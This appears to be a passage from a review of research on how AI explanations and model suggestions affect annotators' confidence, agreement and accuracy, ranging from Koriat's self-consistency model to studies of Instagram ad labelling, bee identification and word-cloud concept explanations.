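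Koriat came to this idea through a 1975 study in which he asked people to match pairs of opposites in languages they had never heard, such as *tuun* and *luk*, with English pairs such as "deep" and "shallow". They did better than chance, as in earlier studies, but they also seemed to know when they were right. Their matches were correct 53.6% of the time when they gave the lowest confidence rating and 65.9% of the time when they gave the highest. This was puzzling because they did not speak the languages.

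The following year, he gave 100 people 85 such pairs, including many chosen because most people were likely to pick the wrong meaning. When the majority was wrong, people were more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one. Across all pairs, average confidence on a four-point scale was 2.53 for majority answers and 2.31 for minority answers. The difference was small, but majority answers received the higher rating for 71 of the 85 pairs.

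In a later study, 41 participants answered 105 general-knowledge questions, such as which actress played Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*, and stated their confidence as a probability. Koriat again included many misleading questions. Confidence averaged 70.9% for majority answers and 64.6% for minority answers, and the difference reached about 20 points on questions that nearly everybody answered the same way. The difference remained after he adjusted for some people being generally more confident than others.

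He then measured discrimination with gamma, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between confidence and being right was 0.47 on questions that most people answered correctly and −0.24 on questions that most people got wrong. *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* (Koriat, 2011) reports that the model's predictions also hold when people judge what they see, such as which of two irregular lines is longer. On this account, confidence usually goes with accuracy because most people are usually right.

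Koriat also compared confidence with accuracy and agreement on 36 of the general-knowledge questions. Confidence was 12.4 percentage points higher than accuracy, but only 6.8 points higher than the share of other participants who gave the same answer. He acknowledges that the misleading questions exaggerate the overconfidence. Still, participants' confidence was a better estimate of how many people would agree with them than of how likely they were to be right. Koriat's explanation is that people mean their rating as a judgement of validity but base it on signs of reliability.

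None of these experiments involved AI explanations, but the self-consistency model shows how an explanation could raise both confidence and agreement. Suppose 60% of the considerations moderators might think of favour calling a post an advertisement, and an explanation adds enough new ones to make it 80%. If each moderator samples seven considerations independently, the average share supporting the label they choose rises from 67% to 81%, so they feel more confident. The chance that two moderators choose the same label rises from 59% to 94%. These increases are the same whether or not the post is an advertisement.

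A researcher who finds that both measures rose therefore does not have two independent pieces of evidence that the explanations helped.

In the general-knowledge study, the correlation between average confidence on a question and the size of the majority was only about 0.5, so the two measures are not interchangeable. Confidence could also depend on other influences, such as how easily people can think of reasons for their answer. Koriat cites an experiment in which people who had to list four reasons became less confident than people who had to list only one, presumably because four reasons are harder to find. An explanation that saves moderators the effort of finding a reason might make them more confident without changing any of their labels.

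### The illusion of explanatory depth

Besides asking people how sure they are of a label, researchers also ask how well they understand the model. Answers to the second question may be even less trustworthy. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand the workings of everyday things, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

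*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the item works, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. A later calculation from two of the studies put the drop at about half a standard deviation. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

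*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one proposed explanation for why people overrate their understanding, which is that they confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. The question "How does this work?" can mean either. An annotator who claims to understand why a model flagged a post may similarly mean only that they can follow the explanation on the screen.

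Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people also lower their ratings of how well they understand something after trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon. The drop in ratings therefore does not come only from discovering specific gaps in knowledge, and some of it may come from a general loss of confidence after attempting a difficult explanation.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted the procedure to AI explanations. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website, where a model predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time. The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the features behind it. Each cell was red if its value raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. For example, one applicant's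 three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could sort the table, load new requests and invent applicants to see what the model would predict.

The study included 107 crowdworkers and 40 people whom a moderator guided through it by video call. Everyone rated their understanding of the model on a seven-point scale at several stages. The guided group skipped the first stage, in which the crowdworkers saw only the predictions.

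| Stage | Crowdworkers | Guided participants |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test on the model's predictions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

In a study by Chromik and colleagues, crowdworkers rated their understanding of a model significantly higher after seeing explanations than before. They then took an eight-question test. Six questions were forward simulation, in which participants chose which of five ranges contained the risk the model would predict. The other two asked which of three applicants the model rated most or least risky. Crowdworkers got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing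 any explanations.

The guided participants lost confidence earlier, when they had to put their understanding into words. They also spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 3.8 for the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were more confident in their guesses, even though those guesses were further from the model's predictions. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people who are willing to make the effort. This is a problem for studies that collect a single rating from crowdworkers, who have little reason to reflect before they give it.

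The experiment does not show that the explanations taught people nothing, because everyone who took the test had seen them and there is no score for comparison. The final drop in ratings may partly be a reaction to a hard test. The researchers had defined a 4 on the scale as understanding which features matter more than others, and someone could understand that much and still choose the wrong risk range. But the results do undermine the use of the rise from 4.33 to 4.75 as evidence of better understanding, since seeing the test results more than reversed it.

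### When confidence is worth having

One argument for confidence ratings is that people act on how sure they feel. A moderator who is sure a post breaks the rules removes it, while one who has doubts may leave it up, defer to the model or ask a colleague. Whether moderators are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong therefore affects the final decision, even if their first answers are no more accurate than before.

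In the example of the 100 decisions, suppose a senior colleague, who is always right, checks every post on which the moderators say they are guessing. Without explanations, the colleague checks 60 posts and 5 wrong decisions get through, whereas with explanations the colleague checks only 36 and 18 get through.

Now suppose that with a better explanation method the moderators also get 70 answers right and are certain about 64 posts, but only 4 of those 64 decisions are wrong. The colleague again checks the other 36 posts, so only 4 wrong decisions get through. Both the workload and the number of errors are lower than with no explanations. Researchers who measured only the accuracy of the moderators' own decisions would miss this improvement. Mean confidence alone would not distinguish the two explanation methods either, because it is 0.82 for both, even though the other method let 18 errors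 through.

Fregosi and colleagues measure the share of decisions in which people responded appropriately to the system's advice, and they count some changes in confidence as appropriate responses. One is when a participant who was already right became more confident after correct advice. Another is when the participant and the system were both wrong but the participant became less confident. The answer stayed wrong, but someone who has begun to doubt a wrong answer is more likely to check it. If only higher confidence counted as success, that doubt would count as a failure of the advice.

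## Labelling studies with and without explanations

Annotators' confidence and agreement both rose with explanations in the Instagram study by Bertaglia and colleagues, an early example of the full test. Three volunteers labelled posts without explanations, four with them and four both ways, which gave seven sets of labels without explanations and eight with them.

Alpha was 0.55 without explanations and 0.64 with them, a rise of about 0.09. Bertaglia and colleagues report the rise as 15.65%, which is relative to the starting value. The seven annotators working without explanations were unanimous on 46.5% of the posts. The eight working with explanations were unanimous on 54.5%, even though a larger group is less likely to be unanimous.

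Afterwards, seven of the eight people who had seen explanations said these had helped them feel more confident. When asked what had been helpful, all eight chose the words and phrases that GPT-3.5 had picked out, but only three chose its reasoning. Participants also suggested showing how likely each post was to be sponsored, so some apparently wanted to see the prediction itself.

The rise in alpha is small compared with the differences between annotators, and Bertaglia and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. Without explanations, alpha for single pairs of volunteers ranged from 0.31 to 0.77, so the group's alpha depended a good deal on who was in it. Comparing only the four volunteers who labelled both with and without explanations avoids this problem, and their alpha also rose, from 0.67 to 0.73. But they labelled the same posts twice, and Bertaglia and colleagues concede that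 this may have affected their agreement, even though the posts came in a new order.

### Agreement with each other and with the model

The volunteers who saw explanations also agreed more with GPT-3.5. The table gives each value without explanations first and with them second.

| Annotators (number without, with) | Alpha | Labels that were "sponsored" | Majority matched GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
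| Everyone (7, 8) | 0.55 → 0.64 | 54.6% → 59.8% | 85.5% → 90.5% |
| Legal experts (2, 2) | 0.52 → 0.62 | 57.3% → 66.5% | 77.5% → 92.0% |
| Non-experts (5, 6) | 0.62 → 0.65 | 53.6% → 57.6% | 81.0% → 88.5% |
| Worked both ways (4, 4) | 0.67 → 0.73 | 53.1% → 54.5% | 78.5% → 87.0% |

The largest change is among the legal experts, but a different pair worked in each condition, so the change may only reflect differences between the pairs. The four annotators who worked in both conditions are better evidence. They labelled about as many posts sponsored as before, but their majority label matched the model's on 17 more posts, so they probably changed some labels in each direction to fit the model.

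Bertaglia and colleagues take that result as a sign that the explanations biased this group. They saw no clear bias in the others, because the share of posts labelled sponsored had risen roughly in step with agreement with the model. That reasoning is weak, because both figures would also have risen if annotators had simply followed the model. They had instructed GPT-3.5 to favour "sponsored" in uncertain cases to counter its tendency to answer no, so following it would have led annotators to label more posts as sponsored.

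Whether following GPT-3.5 did harm depends on how accurate its verdicts were. In the preliminary test of models, it found 89% of the undisclosed advertisements, while two older kinds of classifier found 29% and 11%. But its other scores imply that it labelled only about 71% of all posts correctly and called nearly half of the ordinary posts sponsored. However, Bertaglia and colleagues estimate that about 65% of the 200 posts were sponsored, based on labels that law students had earlier given them under somewhat different definitions. The volunteers' move from 55% to 60% may therefore have brought them closer to the true share.

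The paper's abstract also claims an improvement in accuracy, which refers only to posts with a plain disclosure such as "#ad", where accuracy rose from 90.6% to 93.8%. Those percentages are consistent with 29 and then 30 correct answers out of 32, so the whole gain may come from one easy post. Bertaglia and colleagues warn that annotators who agree "could be wrongly applying a consistent judgement", and they decline to say which group performed best.

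### Suggestions without reasons

One way to find out what a verdict does alone, which the Instagram study could not show, is to leave the reasons out. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, showed crowdworkers labels that a language model had suggested, with no explanation of any kind. In this preregistered experiment, 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations. (The abstract that Schroeder and colleagues published in the conference proceedings gives 350 people.)

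The crowdworkers read 200 quotes from recorded conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic and vaccination. For each quote they ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" (as an influence on health decisions) or "Mistrust or Skepticism" (of the vaccine). Five people labelled each quote. A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels in one of three forms: listed under the quote, listed there with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the answer options. Another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1, an openly available model.

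After the task, participants rated their confidence in their answers from 1 to 5. Every group with suggestions reported significantly more confidence than the control group, and a better understanding of the task and of the community whose conversations they had read. The effects were small to medium. But the suggestions did not significantly change how often people failed test questions about the task (11.6% overall). These questions were easy by design, so they would only have detected serious misunderstandings. Still, a rise in confidence like the one in the Instagram study can occur when annotators see no reasons.

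A partial replication used 200 quotes from conversations in Boston and a longer list of labels. The sentence that reports its result for confidence contradicts itself, so the replication is not firm evidence for or against an effect on confidence. Schroeder and colleagues list "task confidence" among the ratings that rose significantly, then write that confidence in the task did not. They may have meant that task understanding did not rise significantly, since it is the only one of the four ratings missing from the list.

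The suggestions did not save time, although Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that they would. People in the control group took 54 seconds per quote on average, and those with GPT-4's suggestions took between 66 and 79. Those with suggestions also had to rate them, which may account for part of the difference. Assistance may work better on other tasks. In Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, experts adopted 60% of the items an AI system extracted for them and spent 25% less time on the extraction.

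The crowdworkers' labels changed much more than their speed or confidence. Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, in the group that saw the labels already highlighted. If unanimity were taken as a sign of quality, the labels would seem to have improved greatly.

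As a result, annotators identified some themes more often and others less often. In the control group, a majority of annotators found the motivation "Basing decisions on data" in only four quotes, making it the rarest of the three internal motivations. Among annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list, a majority found it in 19. A health department that relied on the second set of labels would get a different picture of why people were vaccinated.

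The change also made the model look better. Researchers often score a model by comparing its labels with human ones, using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the items that belong to a category and wrongly includes few others. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's majority labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. For the label about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

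Schroeder and colleagues conclude that giving several annotators the same model suggestions inherently raises their agreement. A researcher would need reason to believe that the model's judgements are more correct than people's before treating that agreement as evidence of good labels. Schroeder and colleagues also note that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence, and that experts or members of the community might have resisted more.

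### What reasons add to a prediction

Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, asked 1,200 crowdworkers to distinguish three species of wild bee in photographs. The species differ in details such as whether the abdomen is shiny or furry. Each person labelled ten images alone, ten with help from an image classifier and then ten more alone. In one condition, the help consisted of the classifier's prediction without an explanation. Half of the images in each set were hard, meaning the classifier gave the true species a probability below 80%.

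Six groups of 200 people differed only in the help they received. One group saw the classifier's prediction, and another saw the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it. The other four saw the prediction, the confidence and an explanation. For two of these groups, the explanation marked visual concepts as relevant (green) or irrelevant (red) to the prediction. For the other two, it was the three most similar training images that the classifier had placed in the same species.

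All six groups became more accurate with help, but the groups that saw explanations were not noticeably more accurate than the two that did not. The explanations also did not teach people to recognise the bees. When people went back to working alone, they were no better than at the start, although Chiaburu and colleagues point out that the participants may have been tired by then.

Chiaburu and colleagues also report that "user uncertainty" fell from 0.036 without help to 0.015 with it. Their measure is the entropy of the answers that different people gave to the same image, which is close to 0 when nearly everyone answers alike. The drop therefore shows that participants agreed more with each other when the classifier helped them, including those who saw only its prediction. Chiaburu and colleagues describe it as greater confidence, but they did not ask participants how sure they were.

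The groups did differ in how often they gave the classifier's answer when it was wrong:

| What participants saw | Answers that matched a wrong prediction |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 47.3% |
| Prediction and model's confidence | 52.3% |
| Both, with relevant concepts (CoProNN method) | 47.7% |
| Both, with relevant concepts (TCAV method) | 45.3% |
| Both, with similar images (Gradient Similarity method) | 63.0% |
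| Both, with similar images (Representer Point method) | 69.1% |

Since everyone who saw an explanation also saw the model's confidence, 52.3% is the fair comparison. The similar images raised the rate by 11 and 17 percentage points, whereas the concepts lowered it slightly. Only explanations by example led people to copy wrong predictions more often, although the abstract describes this as an effect of explanations in general. A possible reason for the difference is that three photographs of similar-looking bees, all labelled with the predicted species, always look like evidence for the prediction, while a row of concepts marked in red may raise doubts. The percentages are based on few images, since the pool contained only 45 and the classifier got only some of the hard ones wrong.

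Chiaburu and colleagues found that seeing the classifier's prediction without an explanation was enough to increase both accuracy and agreement, and that one type of explanation made people more likely to repeat the classifier's mistakes. If they had only compared people who saw explanations with people who worked alone, explanations would have appeared to produce both gains.

### How a shared cue raises agreement

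A small model with invented numbers shows why these results are to be expected. Two annotators answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the questions. Chance disagreement is 50% because yes and no are equally common, so alpha is 1 − 0.42/0.50 = 0.16.

Now both annotators see the same explanation of each answer, and the explanation implies a label. Each annotator adopts that label on 60% of the questions and judges alone on the rest, exactly as before. The implied label is itself right 70% of the time. Accuracy stays at 70%, because the annotators have swapped some of their own judgements for others that are just as good. But agreement rises:

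- Both annotators adopt the label on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the questions, and there they always agree.
- On the other 64%, at least one of them judges alone, and they agree 58% of the time, as before.

In total, the annotators agree on 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.58 = 73% of the questions. Alpha has nearly tripled, to about 0.46, although the average number of right answers has not increased.

The same calculation works for labels that are right more or less often.

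| Condition | Accuracy | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 70% | 58% | 0.16 |
| Implied label right 90% of the time | 82% | 77% | 0.54 |
| Implied label right 70% of the time | 70% | 73% | 0.46 |
| Implied label right 60% of the time | 64% | 71% | 0.42 |
| Implied label right 50% of the time | 58% | 69% | 0.39 |

In this model, even explanations that argue for a label chosen by coin toss would more than double alpha while lowering accuracy by 12 points. Alpha depends mostly on how often people adopt the shared label and only slightly on whether that label is right.

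A researcher who overlooked the shared cue might assume that the annotators' mistakes were still independent after they saw the explanations. An alpha of 0.46 would then mean that each annotator was right 84% of the time, and the researcher would infer a 14-point gain in accuracy when there was none.

The analysis assumes that the annotators' own mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the model's mistakes, and that each annotator decides whether to adopt a label regardless of what the other does or whether the label is right. It also assumes that all mistakes are equally likely in either direction. Real annotators break these assumptions. Hard items are hard for everyone, so people tend to make the same mistakes even without a model, and a persuasive explanation tends to convince both annotators.

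The most important assumption is that people can't tell good suggestions from bad ones. A useful explanation would help them do so by being visibly flawed when the model is wrong. Suppose the implied label is right 70% of the time, and annotators adopt it on 72% of the questions where it is right but only 32% of those where it is wrong. They still adopt it 60% of the time overall. Their accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, but alpha rises only from 0.46 to 0.49. Agreement therefore barely reflects the ability to reject bad advice, which is perhaps the best thing an explanation can give an annotator.

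### When disagreement is information

The bees have a correct label, and so in principle do the Instagram posts, since an influencer either received something for a post or did not, even if the caption does not reveal it. But no such fact settles whether a speaker's story about the pandemic expresses "Resilience, Connection, & Hope". Two careful readers may disagree, and a researcher may want to know that they do. If two out of five people find a remark insulting, a majority label of "not insulting" hides the reaction of those two. An explanation that persuaded them to go along with the majority would raise alpha, but the researcher would no longer see that people disagreed.

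Human label variation is disagreement that reflects real differences in how people read an item, as opposed to noise. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) looks for such differences in data from four annotators, who had decided whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and had given a reason in their own words. Agreement was modest, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.31 and 0.41 for any two annotators.

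Chen and colleagues then trained classifiers to guess which of the four people had written a given label and reason. After the team removed much of the influence of the sentences themselves, a classifier given a single entry was right about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 entries by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. The annotators therefore had stable habits, which random slips would not produce. But the classifiers may have relied heavily on writing style, and a stable habit isn't necessarily a legitimate reading, since someone who misunderstood the guidelines would keep making the same mistake.

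The main reply to the defence of disagreement is that some disagreement is plain error, which explanations may properly remove. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled attributes of speakers in several languages. When they assigned a label, they were nearly always right (precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels), but they often missed cases, and for many labels they found only about half. A language model caught some they had missed, such as an Italian speaker who remarks that something "doesn't look vegetarian", which counts as a sign that the speaker is vegetarian. If one annotator skims that line and another reads it carefully, they may label the speaker differently without having different perspectives on the line.

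This makes the New York result harder to judge. When the number of quotes labelled "Basing decisions on data" rose from four to 19, the annotators may have adopted GPT-4's broader definition of data. Schroeder and colleagues suspect something similar happened with labels on which GPT-4 and the unassisted crowd differed widely. But the suggestions may also have pointed to passages that tired crowdworkers had missed while checking 20 labels per quote. Agreement would rise in either case, so the increase doesn't show which happened.

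One way to tell error from variation is to have the same people label the same items again some weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers. Suppose two annotators agree with each other on 70% of items. If each also repeats their own earlier label only 70% of the time, they are as consistent with each other as with themselves, and most of the disagreement is probably noise. If each repeats their own label 95% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences. Repetition can't show whether a stable difference is a reasonable reading or a standing mistake, and people may remember their earlier labels. The four Instagram volunteers who labelled everything twice don't provide this test, because they had explanations on only one of the two occasions, so their changes of mind mix ordinary inconsistency with the effect of the explanations.

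Annotators' stated reasons can help explain the stable differences. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons in two collections of sentence-pair judgements into eight types, such as an appeal to factual knowledge or to something that the first sentence does not mention. In one example, two annotators both pointed to something the first sentence did not mention, but one concluded that the sentences contradicted each other and the other that they did not. They had read the text in the same way but differed over where to draw the line between two labels, which clearer guidelines might settle. In another example, two annotators chose the same label for different types of reason, so they had interpreted the text differently despite agreeing on the label.

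Such cases were common enough to affect the averages. In one collection, the overlap between annotators' types of reason was 0.62 (out of 1) on items where all four chose the same label, and still 0.54 where they chose three different labels. In the other collection, it fell further, from 0.76 to 0.50.

Other people can also judge whether a reason holds up. One of the two collections, VariErr, contains 7,732 such judgements on 1,933 reasons. If nobody, including the person who gave it, accepts the reason for a label after seeing it written out, the label was probably a mistake. If people who chose a different label accept the reason, the item probably allows more than one reading, and an explanation that made everyone choose the same label would remove a legitimate answer.

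This check works only if the reasons are the annotators' own. Someone who has just read a model's explanation may repeat it when asked for a reason, and others who have read the same explanation may then accept it. *WhoSaidIt* showed annotators the model's output only after their first judgement, so the project has a record of what they thought before the model could influence them.

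## Studies that rate explanations or ask people to guess the model's output

In the labelling studies, annotators judged items, such as whether a post was sponsored or which species of bee was in a photograph. Other studies ask people to judge the explanation itself, for example by rating its usefulness from 1 to 5. Researchers report a kappa or an alpha in both cases and usually call it inter-annotator agreement, but it measures agreement about different things.

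Two moderators can agree that a post is an advertisement while one rates the explanation 5 and the other rates it 2, and they can agree that an explanation is excellent but still label the post differently. High agreement on ratings is not evidence that the explanations are good. If all the moderators give the same explanations a 1 and all the others a 2, kappa is 1 even though every rating is low. Researchers need high agreement so that they can treat the average rating as a fact about the explanations rather than about the particular people who rated them.

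### How closely people agree on ratings

Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026) report both kinds of agreement in *VISEXMEM*. Their system, VisExMEM, scores how well a caption fits an image. It splits the caption into small claims such as "black dog", finds the part of the image relevant to each claim, checks whether the image supports the claim, and writes an explanation.

To build a test set for such systems, seven annotators judged how well the text fitted the image in 30 shared cases. Their weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, averaged 0.60 across pairs of annotators. In a separate study, three annotators rated explanations from four systems for correctness, grounding in the image, clarity and usefulness, with an average weighted kappa of 0.59. The first value means that annotators judged the fit between text and image similarly, and the second that they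 applied similar standards to explanations.

Even the second reading may be too generous, because the four systems differed so much in quality. Explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol, a large OpenAI model, averaged 4.85 out of 5 for usefulness and those from VisExMEM averaged 4.75, while two older systems averaged 3.65 and 2.13. If each usefulness rating were the system's average plus random noise of about 0.9 points, annotators would agree only by chance on which of a system's explanations were better, but a weighted kappa calculated over all four systems together would still be about 0.59. Even if annotators agree that one system is poor, they may not be able to distinguish the best two.

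The annotators also rated the image regions that a system had highlighted as evidence. Most of these ratings were near the top of the scale, which can lower kappa even when annotators mostly agree (the prevalence effect). Roy and colleagues therefore report both the weighted kappa, which was 0.58, and the share of paired ratings within one point of each other, which was 86.9%.

Near-agreement has the opposite weakness, since it can be high by chance. If annotators rated at random, giving a 5 to 70% of regions, a 4 to 20% and a 3 to 10%, two of them would be within one point of each other 86% of the time. With random ratings spread evenly over the five points, they would be that close 52% of the time. The near-agreement of 86.9% could therefore mean very little by itself. The kappa of 0.58 is better evidence, because random ratings would score about 0.

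Agreement on ratings can be much lower than this. *SALKG* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studied models that answer commonsense questions using a knowledge graph, a network of linked concepts. The explanations mark the concepts that helped. When people judged how useful these explanations were, Fleiss' kappa was as low as 0.21 and 0.13. Another example is the unreliable rankings in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, which Augenstein (2021) reprints in the thesis *Towards Explainable Fact Checking*.

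The word "useful" may be part of the problem. Chan and colleagues call a concept useful if it pushes the model toward the correct answer. One of their questions asks what kind of store a merchant who sells produce has, and the answer is "market". The explanation marks "market", "produce" and "merchant" as useful, but not "store" or "shop". A reader who knows nothing about the model's calculations could reasonably object that "store" is relevant to a question about stores. Another reader might accept the explanation because it contains the answer.

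The average rating can still be informative when agreement is low. If each person's rating is a noisy measurement of the same underlying quality, averaging removes some of the noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, ratings with a reliability of 0.13 for one person reach 0.31 when averaged over three people and 0.75 over twenty. But this works only if there is one underlying quality. If some raters reward brevity and others reward detail, a larger panel gives a more stable average of two different preferences.

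### Explanations without content

People can also give consistently high ratings to explanations that contain no information. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. For a small number of copies, people agreed almost as often when the person said they had to make copies, which doesn't explain why they should go first, as when they said they were in a rush.

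*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the same thing happens with software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw explanations that sounded like reasons but conveyed no information. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones.

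A content moderator might see an empty explanation such as "The model flagged this post because its analysis of the text indicated advertising," which points to no evidence and would suit any flagged post. The study by Eiband and colleagues had only about ten people in each group and could easily have missed a real difference in trust, so it does not prove that empty explanations work as well as real ones. But it does give researchers a reason to include empty explanations in any rating study. If real explanations score 4.2 and empty ones score 4.0, most of the 4.2 reflects how people respond to being given a reason of any kind.

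### Guessing what the model did

In forward simulation, people guess the model's output, which tests what they can do with an explanation instead of collecting their opinions of it. The correct answer is the model's output, which the researcher can look up for every item, even when the task has no agreed answer, as with the labels for the pandemic stories.

Guessing studies need to control for ways people can guess the model's output without understanding the model. People can often guess an accurate model's output by solving the task themselves, so researchers should include many items the model got wrong. The explanation can also reveal the output. For example, an explanation that begins "This review is positive because" would let everyone guess correctly without learning anything about the model.

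Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid both problems. They used one small classifier that judged film reviews and another that predicted people's income from a table of facts about them. Participants first studied some examples with the model's outputs and guessed its outputs for new cases. Then they studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the guesses. They saw no explanations while guessing, so any improvement had to come from what they had learned about the model. The cases included equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs of each kind.

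In a second test, participants saw an input with the model's output and guessed how the output would change if the input were edited. Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods this way and found clear evidence of a benefit in only two situations. LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, helped people predict the income model's outputs. A method that compares the input with typical examples helped them predict outputs for edited inputs.

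Participants also rated the explanations on a seven-point scale, but these ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped them guess the model's output. The models in the study are long out of date, but the finding is about how people judge explanations, and later studies have found similar results with very different systems.

### Shared misreadings of word clouds

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, measured annotators' correct guesses, agreement and confidence in the same study, so the three can be compared. Their method, CLVQ-VAE, looks for concepts inside a language model, which processes text in layers and represents each word at each layer as a long list of numbers. CLVQ-VAE replaces each word's list at a lower layer with the closest of 400 stored lists, and learns to reconstruct a higher layer from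 the result. Words that share a stored list form a concept. The rival method clusters the words' lists by similarity.

To explain the model's verdict on a sentence from a film review, the team found the word that had influenced the verdict most, looked up the concept that word belonged to, and drew a word cloud of the concept's words. Fourteen annotators saw word clouds for 19 sentences, but not the sentences themselves, the model's verdicts or the correct labels. For each cloud, they guessed whether the model had judged the sentence positive or negative, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

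The first three rows of the table are results from the paper. The last two are calculations that assume the annotators made independent errors and that both labels were equally common.

| | Clustering | CLVQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 54.1% | 78.2% |
| Mean confidence (out of 10) | 5.98 | 8.44 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.59 | 0.864 |
| Kappa expected from that share of correct guesses | 0.01 | 0.32 |
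| Correct guesses needed to reach the reported kappa | 88% | 96% |

Under those assumptions, kappa simplifies to (2*a* − 1)², where *a* is the share of correct guesses. This gives 0.32 for *a* = 0.782 and 0.01 for *a* = 0.541.

The reported kappas are far higher, so the annotators must often have made the same mistakes rather than erring independently. Uneven use of the two labels cannot explain the gap. If the model's verdicts were evenly split, independent errors could produce a kappa of at most about 0.39 for CLVQ-VAE and 0.04 for clustering, however strongly the annotators favoured one label.

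One pattern that would fit the CLVQ-VAE results is that most annotators were right about 15 of the clouds and wrong about the other four, with a single person dissenting on ten of the 19. If all 14 annotators judged every cloud, and six of the dissents were on clouds that the majority got right, that makes 208 correct guesses out of 266, or 78.2%, and a kappa of about 0.85. (The paper does not make clear whether all 14 judged both methods' clouds or seven judged each, and the percentages are consistent with either.)

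It is easy to see why annotators make the same mistakes in this task. If a word cloud consists mostly of words of praise, everyone will guess "positive". If the model's output was negative, they will all be wrong, and they will probably feel sure of their answer.

The clustering results show that agreement can be misleading. The annotators' kappa was 0.59, which is moderate by the usual convention, but their guesses about the model's verdict were wrong nearly half the time, only slightly better than tossing a coin. The kappa alone might therefore make the clustering clouds seem more useful than they were, because they led people to agree without reliably leading them to the right answer.

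A simple model can separate these two properties. Assume each cloud has one natural reading, which each annotator independently gives with the same probability, and that this reading matches the model's verdict on some share of the clouds. The reported figures then imply:

| | Clustering | CLVQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who give the natural reading | 88% | 96% |
| Clouds whose natural reading matches the model's verdict | 55% | 80% |

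If the clustering clouds had been as easy to read as those from CLVQ-VAE, but their natural readings had been right no more often, kappa would have risen from 0.59 to 0.86 and correct guesses only from 54% to 55%. Almost all of the improvement in guessing therefore comes from natural readings being right more often, which kappa does not measure.

Garg and colleagues instead treat the three measures, all of which favour their method, as separate advantages. They take the higher kappa as a sign of more consistent interpretations, the higher confidence as a sign of clearer concepts, and the correct guesses as a sign that the clouds communicate the model's reasoning more faithfully. The first claim is sound. The second is plausible, but the average confidence does not show whether people were less confident about the clouds they misread. Koriat's account also predicts that confidence and agreement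 will rise together, because clouds with one-sided evidence produce both.

Garg and colleagues' third claim, that people could recover the model's verdict even when it was wrong, has the best evidence in the study. The sentences included roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts of each kind, so clouds that reflected only the sentences' true sentiment would have led to about 50% correct guesses. The overall accuracy of 78.2% supports a weak version of the claim. Even if the annotators guessed every correct verdict, they must also have guessed between 54% and 59% of the incorrect ones to reach that figure. Whether they did much better depends on how their errors were divided between the two groups.

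But a cloud can reveal the model's verdict without showing how the model reached it. The annotators saw a cloud for the same sentence whose verdict they were guessing, and many of the stored lists contain words mostly from texts with one label. For example, the word "entertainment" in a positive review went to a list on which 97% of the words came from positive reviews. The test by Hase and Bansal was stricter because participants had to apply what they had learned to cases without explanations.

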